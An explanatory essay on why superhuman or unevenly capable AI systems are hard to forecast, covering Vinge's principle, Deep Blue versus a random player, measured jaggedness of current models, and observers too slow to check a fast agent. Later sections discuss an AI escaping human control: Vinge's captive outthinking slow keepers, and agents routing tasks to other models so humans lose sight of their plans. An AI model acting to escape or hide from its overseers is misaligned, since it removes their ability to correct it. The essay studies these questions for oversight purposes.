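# Uneven AI abilities and which kinds of superiority make an agent's plans hard to foresee

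## Predicting that a stronger agent will win without predicting its moves

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far exceeds human beings in nearly every field of thought. A machine could reach that level by thinking much as people do but faster, by running as a great many copies that share the work, by knowing more than any one person knows, or by reasoning and judging better. A common claim is that people could not foresee what such a system would do. Whether this is true depends on which of these advantages the system has and on who is trying to foresee its actions. That person or team is the *observer*, who has a given stock of knowledge, amount of time and set of tools. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an aim, such as a chess program, a burglar or a company.

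### Forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the most familiar division, into three kinds of superintelligence, in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A *collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

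*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. To distinguish speed from numbers, the guide notes that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. According to the guide, Bostrom thinks each form suits different tasks at first (its "direct reach"), but any of them could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same.

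A system can also have one form of superintelligence without another. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who want to make AI safer by limiting it on purpose, point out that a system on slow hardware could think at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality. Bostrom's scheme has no separate category for breadth of knowledge. Trazzi and Yampolskiy include it in quality, and would not give a system more than 10 gigabytes of storage because that is enough for an offline copy of Wikipedia. It is better to treat breadth as a fourth advantage, because a system can hold an encyclopedia and still reason badly with it, and an observer who lacks a fact is in a different position from one who has all the facts but cannot work out what follows.

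Two decades before Bostrom's book, Vernor Vinge made a simpler distinction in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity", and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind with something more, which no speedup of a human-level mind would supply. He said he couldn't specify what that was, but he thought the difference was profound and illustrated it with a dog's mind run at very high speed. Weak superhumanity is the same as Bostrom's speed superintelligence, and strong superhumanity is close to his quality superintelligence. Vinge has no category for collective superintelligence, though his essay includes large computer networks among several ways superhuman intelligence might arrive.

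*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) drops these distinctions and sets a single threshold for superintelligence, which is outperforming large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. It sets the threshold that high to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. In its example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. This is a reasonable measure of capability, but one system might meet it mainly through speed and another mainly through judgement, and that difference is what an observer most needs to know for forecasting. The paper does allow that a real system's profile may be jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others compared with people.

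### Vinge's principle

Vinge ran into the problem of foresight when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a character much smarter than the author would do.

The article *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, an online reference work on the safety of advanced AI, generalizes this difficulty. It states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If an amateur could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move she predicted it would make in her position. Amateurs do not play that well,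 so she cannot predict the moves. Deep Blue's programmers likewise gave up the ability to work out its moves in their heads when they built a machine that played better than they did.

The argument rules out foreseeing every move, but a beginner can still foresee many of them. For example, if one side captures a queen and the other can recapture, the other usually will. The argument shows only that the observer must fail to predict the moves that account for the difference in strength. Yampolskiy (2019) presents the unpredictability of smarter-than-human AI as a formal impossibility result, but with a similar qualification. He claims that nobody can predict such a system's specific actions "precisely and consistently", so it may still be possible to predict some of them, or all of them roughly.

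A reader of the Arbital article objected that anyone with paper and enough patience could work out Deep Blue's moves by hand. The reader accepted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, but suspected that Deep Blue was therefore only faster than people and not better, which would blur the distinction between speed and quality. The distinction still works well enough for forecasting, since a prediction that arrives years after the game is useless. But the objection shows something the principle leaves implicit, which is that an observer may have every line of Deep Blue's code and still lack the time or machinery to use it.

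### Surer of the result, less sure of the move

An observer who cannot predict an agent's moves may still predict the result very well. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind. As the observer comes to think an agent is more intelligent, she becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict where it would move its bishop, but they could predict that it would try to win and would probably succeed.

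The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. Yudkowsky has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, but he knows it will end up at the airport.

A forecast that a stronger agent will win depends on two beliefs, one about the agent's aim and one about its ability to achieve it. Yudkowsky says he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's games because he knows what Kasparov wants on a chessboard. Without that knowledge, most of the forecast would have no basis. Arbital argues that an observer could still infer something about how an agent pursues an unknown aim. People who found an enormous alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables could guess that it moved energy efficiently, and that somebody had designed it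 to, without knowing what the energy was for, so an observer may be surer of an agent's methods than of its purposes.

One objection is that processes without intelligence often have unpredictable steps and a predictable outcome too, so this combination can hardly be the mark of a superior mind. A comment quoted in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, gives the example of a fair coin. Nobody can predict the individual tosses, but everybody can predict that about half will be heads. Readers of the original essay made a similar point about gravity and the pinball machine, where the bounces are unpredictable but the ball ends at the bottom.

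### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The reply comes from a thought experiment in Arbital's article on Vingean uncertainty. An observer plays chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves she writes down a probability for every legal move. Even if she understands nothing about chess, she can still give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. Over many such turns, the moves she marked 5% will be played 5% of the time, so her probabilities are well calibrated, though not very informative. A stronger player would spread the probabilities less evenly.

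Imagine that a player called RandomBlue takes Deep Blue's place. It chooses each move at random, without any calculation, using the probabilities the observer assigned to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. If she gave a certain rook move a 30% chance, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, and she considers them equally likely to surprise her.

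However, she expects very different games. She expects to lose to Deep Blue, but RandomBlue plays a mixture of her guesses, including weak moves that she gave a small probability only because she could not rule them out, and it will eventually play one. If such moves carry 2% of the probability at each turn, the chance that it plays at least one within forty turns is about 55%.

The difference is clearest when the machine makes a surprising move. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the machine can either recapture a piece, which the observer thinks gives it a 60% chance of winning, or sacrifice a knight. She thinks the sacrifice has a 5% chance of being sound. A sound sacrifice would win 90% of the time and an unsound one 10%. Deep Blue can calculate whether the sacrifice is sound and will play it only if it is, so she expects Deep Blue to sacrifice with 5% probability. RandomBlue,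 by construction, also sacrifices 5% of the time. Assume that the two play equally well after this move.

Before the move, she gives Deep Blue a 61.5% chance of winning and RandomBlue 57.7%. The position is the same in both games, and she thinks each opponent is equally likely to sacrifice the knight. If Deep Blue does, she raises its chance to 90%, because it would not have played an unsound sacrifice. If RandomBlue does, she lowers its chance to 14%, because a random draw is no evidence that the move is sound, and she still thinks it 95% likely to be a blunder.

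Arbital states the reason in terms of expected utility (EU), here the machine's estimate of how likely it is to win after a given move. Deep Blue plays a move z only if EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y. So when it plays z, the observer learns that it rated z above every alternative, including the move she thought best. Either her favourite was worse than she believed, or z is better than she believed. The first explanation is sometimes right, as when a strong player in trouble makes a strange move. According to Arbital, the second is more likely in general, because a move that looked unpromising had to be rated above every alternative, not just her favourite.

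Predicting that Deep Blue will win is therefore different from predicting the total of many coin tosses. Given the odds on a single toss, the observer can calculate that a thousand tosses will produce between 470 and 530 heads about 95 times in 100. If she followed her probabilities for Deep Blue's moves through to the end of the game in the same way, she would get a prediction about RandomBlue. She believes Deep Blue will win because of what she knows about its aim and its strength. Arbital notes that this belief can differ from the prediction her move probabilities imply only because she lacks the computing power to trace all the consequences of each position herself.

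A reader commenting on *Expected Creative Surprises*, a companion essay by Yudkowsky from the same week, suggests that all this is just asymmetric information, the economist's term for a deal in which one party knows more than the other. The reader adds that someone facing a better-informed opponent can avoid losing money only by refusing some bets. This is a fair description of the knight sacrifice, since Deep Blue can calculate whether it works and the observer cannot. But the seller of a used car knows things about its past that the buyer cannot discover by looking, whereas in chess every relevant fact is on the board. The observer lacks the ability to calculate the consequences, so telling her more about the position would not help.

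The comparison separates two kinds of unpredictability. An agent shows *strategic unpredictability* when the observer cannot foresee its moves and those moves serve its aim. Deep Blue meets both conditions, while RandomBlue and the coin meet only the first. Yudkowsky made the same contrast in 2008 between the "creative" unpredictability of intelligence and the "noisy" unpredictability of a random number generator.

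Surprise alone is therefore poor evidence of superiority. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program can surprise people by searching possibilities they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall. Arbital interprets most anecdotes about surprising algorithms this way. To find out which kind of unpredictability she faces, an observer can record her forecasts and check how the agent fared after moves she thought unlikely. If it tended to do better than she expected, she is facing something like Deep Blue.

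### Where the best play is within reach

Vinge's principle applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes tic-tac-toe. *What is Vinge's principle?* describes the game as having a ceiling. Every position has a best move, or several equally good ones, and an ordinary adult can learn them all. Even a superintelligent computer could only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies, because there is no new winning strategy to invent.

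The observer still cannot always predict which square the machine will play next, because it may choose any of several equally good moves. But she knows in advance that none of them will get it more than a draw, so the remaining unpredictability gives it no strategic advantage.

A rich domain, by contrast, is one too complicated for the observer to work out the best play. *Rich domain* also requires that the domain's known mechanics not let her put firm limits on what could happen, while *What is Vinge's principle?* treats either condition as enough. Chess as the rulebook describes it is therefore rich under the definition in *What is Vinge's principle?* but not the one in *Rich domain*, because nobody can search all of it but everybody knows that no sequence of legal moves will empty the opponent's bank account. The first condition is the one that matters for predicting moves, while the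 second determines how bad a surprise can be.

In a real game, players can also act outside the rules. *Real is rich* notes that a player at a physical board could annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, or switch pieces while nobody is looking. Arbital imagines a tic-tac-toe machine that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. The article does not present this far-fetched scenario as likely, but uses it to show that the guarantee of a draw covers only what happens on the nine squares. An observer who relies on that guarantee needs a separate reason to believe that the machine cannot act anywhere else.

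### Six ways a forecast fails

An observer can't predict Deep Blue's moves because it calculates further ahead than she can. An agent can be hard to predict for other reasons too, but neither Bostrom nor Arbital classifies them. The table below is a working classification, and the boundaries between its rows are not always sharp.

| How the forecast fails | Everyday example | What the observer lacked |
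|---|---|---|
| She never thought of the move | A shopkeeper bars the door and the windows. The burglar comes through the wall from the empty shop next door. | The idea |
| She thought of the move but valued it wrongly | A passenger knows the side street and thinks it slow. The taxi takes it and arrives early. | A correct estimate |
| She foresaw the move too late | A goalkeeper works out where the penalty is going when the ball is already past her. | Time |
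| There were too many moves to follow | One teacher watches thirty children in a playground, any one of whom would be easy to keep up with. | Attention |
| The agent chose against the forecast | A boy knows that his sister will look under the bed, so he hides his sweets in the piano. | A forecast that the boy could not guess |
| The move was partly random | A friend tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants. | Nothing, since 50% was the best forecast available |

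These failures have different causes and need different remedies. Another teacher would help in the playground, but a second sister would be little use against the boy if she also started with the bed. Advance warning of the plan would have saved the shopkeeper, who would have seen at once that the wall was weak. The passenger had already thought of the side street but needed to learn that it was quick. The extreme case of wrong valuation is what Arbital calls *strong cognitive uncontainability*, in which the agent relies on facts that the observer does not have, so the observer would not recognise the plan as a good one even if somebody showed it to her.

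Only the coin-tossing friend needs chance to be unpredictable. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) observed that anyone who could predict their own actions could deliberately do something else, and that systems with no randomness produce surprises all the time. The boy with the sweets may always put them where he thinks his sister will not look, and she could predict him perfectly if she knew what he thought she would predict.

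Each of these failures depends on the observer as well as the agent. The visitor cannot predict the friend's route to the airport, but any local easily could. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes a similar point about a novice who faces a modern chess program. She cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but she can be quite sure that it will not reach out and upset the pieces. A grandmaster would foresee more of the moves than she does. If the program uses no random numbers and its search always runs the same way, even an observer who plays no better than the novice can learn every move in advance by running a second copy on a faster computer.

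## How uneven the abilities of current AI systems are

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), its abilities are *jagged*, meaning that the same model can outdo experts at one task and fail at a closely related one. An observer who expects Deep Blue to win assumes that it is strong in every position the game might reach, but she cannot assume that a language model is strong at every task it might face.

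### Where the word comes from

*Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the use of "jagged" to describe AI to a paper that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors posted in September 2023. They described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem no harder. Their evidence was a field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI considerably improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

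In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best models could solve complex mathematical problems and still get very simple ones wrong, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy admitted that he might have come across the phrase before.

### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers noticed that AI abilities were uneven before anyone called this "jaggedness". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), traces the observation to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for basic perception. The paper also proposes a way to measure jaggedness. Since people's abilities are uneven too, it compares a system's profile with the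 human one. A system counts as smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as people.

For each task they take the system's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 2 means that the system scored two standard deviations above the average person. They then clip z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one enormous score cannot swamp the others. The *jaggedness index* J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

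J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| Test | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8%) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
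| Jaggedness index J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, so the distance shrank and the index fell by 0.60.

The paper presents the example as an illustration and does not endorse the two benchmarks, and two tasks cannot show how uneven a general-purpose system is. The comparison groups also differ: the mathematics average comes from people the paper treats as experts, and the puzzle average from people in general. Compared with all adults, both models would almost certainly reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise the indices to 2.01 and 1.26. Because the tests have maximum scores, a machine that made no mistakes on either would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and therefore an index of 0.47 rather than 0.

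The index also leaves out information, so an observer needs the whole unclipped profile. A system scores 0 whether it is equally bad or equally good at everything. Because of the clipping, a system that is 3 standard deviations above people in one field and 30 above them in another also scores 0, although its plans in the second field might be much harder to foresee.

### Profiles that researchers have measured

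*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. It divides intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each, so a system that matches a well-educated adult scores 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, and 9 for general knowledge, but only 4 for visual processing. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Because the scale stops at the human level, it can be used to find a system's weaknesses but not to measure how far the system surpasses people where it is strong.

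*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports how six models of the GPT-4 generation scored on parts of a standard adult intelligence test, which has an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. All six scored between 139 and 150 for working memory, which puts them in the top 1% of people. In perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, five of the six scored below the first percentile. The exception, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the tenth percentile.

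These scores compare every ability with the same human population, so they suit Morris and colleagues' formula better than the two-test example does. With a limit of 3, the highest possible index for three scores is 2.83. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for verbal comprehension, working memory and perceptual reasoning (136, 150 and 50) give an index of 2.70, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (145, 145 and 81) give 2.01.

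Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote harder tests and gave them to six successive Gemini models. In one test, the model has to work out which shapes would balance a set of scales. One version describes the scales in words, and the other shows them in pictures. In another test, the model has to identify what is missing from an image.

| Gemini model | Scales in words (% correct) | Scales in pictures (% correct) | Missing part of an image (% correct) |
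|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46.2 | 30.8 | 53.1 |
| 1.5 Pro | 61.5 | 28.2 | 55.1 |
| 2.5 Flash | 87.2 | 69.2 | 53.1 |
| 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| 3.0 Flash | 94.9 | 92.3 | 69.4 |
| 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 97.4 | 79.6 |

The paper calls the models' visual-perceptual organization "largely stagnant". That fits the first three models on the missing-part test but not the last three, which improved steadily. The test has only 49 items, so the final score is uncertain by about 12 points either way. On the scales, the gap between scores on the verbal and picture versions grew to 33 points with Gemini 1.5 Pro. It had disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because the verbal version had become too easy to show further progress.

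Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled a broader range of abilities in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability each question demands. They then gave the questions to six AI systems and used a statistical model to infer from the right and wrong answers how far each system's abilities extend. The average across the six systems was highest for semantic memory (knowledge of facts), at 5.59, followed by social cognition at 4.08 and language at 4.02. The average was 1.99 for action planning, 1.22 for instrumental reasoning and 0.29 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight).

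These numbers are less precise than they look. Each ability has its own scale, so a 4 in language and a 4 in planning need not be equally impressive. The systems were also about as accurate on questions that require planning (57.3%) as on questions that require factual knowledge (59.0%). Most questions require several abilities at once, so the statistical model has to estimate which one caused each failure, and the three lowest abilities were the hardest to separate from the others.

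Comparing systems on a single ability is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning, far ahead of the next system at 2.37. Apart from such differences in level, all six systems had much the same profile of strengths and weaknesses, so an observer who finds a weak spot in one has reason to look for it in the others.

None of these three studies covers the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Hendrycks and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Prunty and colleagues tested no Anthropic models and only three from OpenAI: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends retesting every new model before repeating that AI cannot do something, and the Gemini results show how quickly such a statement can go out of date.

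### What jaggedness does to a forecast

Anthropic once let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner recounts that a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, and Claude said it would consider the offer but did not really want it. The refusal was probably a mistake rather than a shrewd business decision, since Claude also sold metal cubes at a loss after failing to look up what they cost.

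An observer who can't foresee the moves of a uniformly stronger agent can still predict the outcome. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, she raises her estimate of its chances. But when a system's abilities are uneven, she doesn't know whether it is good at the task she is watching, so the outcome is uncertain as well.

Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that a system is strong in the field where it is now acting. A strong system would surprise her 30% of the time, because it finds good moves that she overlooks, and a weak one would surprise her 20% of the time, because it blunders. Out of 100 such situations, 50 involve a strong system, which produces 15 surprises, and 50 involve a weak one, which produces 10. A surprising move therefore raises the probability that the system is strong only from 50% to 15/25, or 60%.

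Her forecast of the result hardly changes either. If a strong system succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, whether or not the move was surprising, she would give the system a 50% chance of success before the move and 58% afterwards. If she had known it was strong, she would have said 90%. If the surprises are independent, she would need to see eight surprising moves in a row to be 95% sure it was strong.

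The observer learns much more from the result of a surprising move than from the surprise itself. If the move succeeds, the probability that the system is strong rises from 60% to 93%. Her record of how surprising moves turned out is therefore still useful, but she needs a separate one for each field. This works for a small shop, where a bad purchase costs a few dollars. It helps less with decisions that nobody can reverse or whose results take years to appear.

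A person's ability in one field is evidence of ability in related fields. Somebody who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add up a shopping bill. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* stresses that this inference fails for AI, and cites researchers at Apple who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days, with the added detail that five of them were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

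A model that is larger or reasons for longer does not always do better. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, and others in which accuracy fell when a model used more computation for reasoning.

### Why an average score can mislead

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has a mathematical model of how unevenness affects users. In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, less accurately the further they are from those points. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error is X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average.

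Gans compares the line to a bridge that rests on pylons. Suppose spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span under their feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered at random, as Gans assumes in the full model, a user's task falls on average in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

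Users therefore meet a system's weak spots more often than an average over the gaps would suggest. But this effect depends on how the benchmark takes its average. A benchmark whose questions were distributed like users' tasks would measure the risk correctly, because most of its questions would also fall in the long gaps.

Gans also argues that making models larger does not remove the unevenness. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. The system's errors become smaller but remain as unevenly distributed as before. This conclusion depends on his assumption that new knowledge arrives everywhere at the same rate. A developer who looked for the longest gaps and trained the model on those would make the spans more even.

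A user who can see the pylons can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, which makes even a system that is too unreliable to use blindly worth using. But learning where the pylons are takes experience, and Gans shows that this learning is slow when tasks differ from one another in many ways.

### How well people and statistical methods predict success

People tend to judge what an AI system can do as they would judge a colleague, by generalizing from the answers they have seen. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and co-authors set out to measure this habit, which they called the human generalization function. The habit is a poor guide to a system with uneven abilities. Morris and colleagues report that, in the consultants' experiment, how hard a task seemed to people did not correlate with whether AI could do it. They also warn that users who see a system excel at one task may trust it too much on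 others.

AI systems are also unreliable at predicting their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models from three families to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, so an observer who corrected for the overconfidence could still learn something from their estimates.

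She can do better with access to a model's internal workings. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity inside open-source models after the models had read a question but before they began to answer. A simple statistical test using only this activity predicted whether the answer would be right, and was more accurate than the models' stated confidence. The researchers had fitted the test to trivia questions. It also worked on other sets of factual questions, but did poorly on questions that require mathematical reasoning.

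Another approach measures the questions as well as the systems. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) introduces 18 scales for the demands a question makes on abilities such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. The method, ADeLe, uses a language model to rate each question on every scale. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the first collection contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A system's answers show the level of demand at which it starts to fail on each scale. An observer can then predict whether the system will answer a new question correctly by comparing those levels with the question's demands.

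Prunty and colleagues, who built their workplace profiles on this method, explain its appeal with the example of a high jumper. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict what will happen at any height, but knowing only that the athlete cleared 85% of her jumps is of little help without knowing how high the bar was. They add that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one whose failures are unpredictable.

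Zhou and colleagues report that the profiles robustly predict success on new questions. But a scale from 0 to 5 does not show whether level 3 in one ability is as rare among people as level 3 in another. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) addresses this by defining each level as L = −log p, where p is the share of the world's population that could answer the question. If the logarithm is to base 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, whatever ability it requires. An observer could measure jaggedness directly on this shared scale. However, the people who take a test are rarely typical of the world's population, and the method relies on a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done.

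AI systems' performance on whole jobs is harder to forecast than their performance on single questions. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) predicted how well systems would perform as agents from their scores on tests of basic abilities, and checked each prediction on a family of models left out when fitting the formula. On a scale of 0 to 100, it predicted 68.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.1, and 66.5 for Claude Opus 5, which scored 72.8. Neither error is large, but the predictions ranked the two models in the wrong order. For banking tasks, adding data on how the systems had behaved in operation improved the predictions.

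All these methods predict whether a system will succeed without predicting its moves. They can help an observer decide whether to treat a surprising move with respect, as she would Deep Blue's, or with suspicion, as she would RandomBlue's. Because they need questions with known answers, they help least where a system may already be better than anyone who could check its work.

### Whether the unevenness will last

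Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects AI to keep improving but to stay bad at some important things for a good while. Her main reason is that developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Nobody can check a business strategy this way, because its results take years to appear.

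She also points out that some jobs depend on information that is hard to give to a model. A programmer can paste in a whole codebase, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to deal with several awkward computer systems and out-of-date guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception. In other settings, such as military work, opponents try to make the AI system fail. Much work that is thought of as mental also has a physical side, as when an event planner walks through a venue.

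The opposing view is that AI will soon automate AI research, and that the automated researchers will then fix any remaining weaknesses. Toner accepts that this may be right. Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be "an artifact of a particular moment in time" and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacked.

The evidence so far supports both sides. The gap between performance on words and on pictures closed over six Gemini models, while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But a shrinking gap on benchmarks is weak evidence against Toner, because benchmark questions all have checkable answers, and she expects developers to improve checkable tasks first. A better test would follow the same systems over several years on work like the grant manager's.

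Even if the unevenness eventually disappears, the order in which systems overcome their weaknesses matters to observers in the meantime. Toner argues that people who think only about the end point miss this. A system that learned to plan before it learned to check its facts would surprise observers in different ways from one that learned to check its facts first.

### Whether a jagged system is safer

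Morris and colleagues give an argument on each side. The first is that a jagged system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complicated plan alone. An attack with a biological weapon, for example, requires reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge. A system that lacked one of these would need help from people, who would then have a chance to see what it was doing. On this view, the warning sign is a system with more even abilities and a higher minimum level.

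The contrasting case is the "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system with superhuman skill in one field and little awareness of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. For example, a program that was brilliant at finding savings in a hospital's budget but did not understand what the equipment was for could do great harm without planning to.

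The first argument is about a system that escapes human control by carrying out a long plan of its own, and the second is about accidents and misuse. The same system could pose less of the first danger and more of the second. Which danger matters more depends on which abilities the system lacks. A system that cannot operate a bank account has to ask somebody who can, and that person may refuse. But it has no reason to ask anyone if it cannot tell when an instruction has gone wrong.

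The need for human help may also be temporary. Morris and colleagues point out that tools can substantially change what a model can do, and suggest that agents could use published jaggedness profiles to choose other models with the skills they lack. A system that cannot read a chart could then pass it to one that can. An observer who relied on the system asking a person for help would lose that chance to see its plan, even though the system itself would be as jagged as before.

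## Acting faster than observers can forecast

An observer who understands a task and knows how good a system is at it may be able to work out the system's next action, but only after the system has taken it. A speed superintelligence, which thinks as a person does but much faster, would put its observers in this position at almost every step. More time may be all they need to forecast its actions.

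### A forecast that arrives too late

Suppose an agent manages a company's advertising budget and takes one step every 10 minutes. A team of analysts needs 3 hours to forecast one step from the latest state of the accounts. If they start at noon, the agent acts at 12:10, but their forecast of that action isn't ready until 3:00. By then the agent has taken another 17 steps.

At this rate one team can forecast only one step in 18. If the company hired 17 more teams and had a different team start every 10 minutes, every step would get its own forecast, but each forecast would still arrive 2 hours 50 minutes after the action. Hiring more teams doesn't shorten the delay because each team still takes just as long to make a forecast.

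Forecasting further ahead is even harder. To have a forecast ready in time, the analysts would have to predict the step the agent will take at 3:10, which is the nineteenth and may depend on the 18 before it. Predicting all nineteen at 3 hours each would take 57 hours. Even if they got each step right 90% of the time, they would get all nineteen right only 14% of the time. They might do better to forecast where the budget will end up, just as an observer can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing how.

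If the agent has to wait for a forecast before each step, one team can forecast every step in time, but a 48-step job that used to take 8 hours now takes 6 days. Making the agent wait only before steps that nobody can undo causes much less delay. A job with one such step takes 10 hours 50 minutes, but somebody has to recognise that step when it comes.

The analysts could also use faster tools, but only up to a point. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware* applies Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a computer gains from speeding up part of its work, to people working with machines. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

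1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose software takes over 2 of the team's 3 hours of work and does that part 100 times faster. The forecast now takes just over 61 minutes, so the team is about 2.9 times faster. Even with infinitely fast software, the forecast would still take the hour that the people need, and the agent takes six steps in that time. According to the article, human reaction time and short-term memory are no better than they were in our grandparents' day, so people increasingly limit the speed of any system they are part of.

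Late forecasts are still worth keeping because they show why the observer can't foresee the agent's actions in time. If they are consistently right, the agent's speed is the only obstacle, and slowing the agent down would restore her foresight. If they are wrong however long she takes, the agent has some other advantage too, and slowing it down will not be enough.

### Vinge's captive

Vinge used an extreme case of this problem to argue against Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked at home, with only limited data access to the outside, by keepers who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way to escape within years of the prisoner's own time.

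At that ratio, one second for the keepers is 11.6 days for the captive, and one minute is almost two years. A keeper who leaves for five minutes may return to a captive that has been planning for more than nine years. Vinge expected such a mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought.

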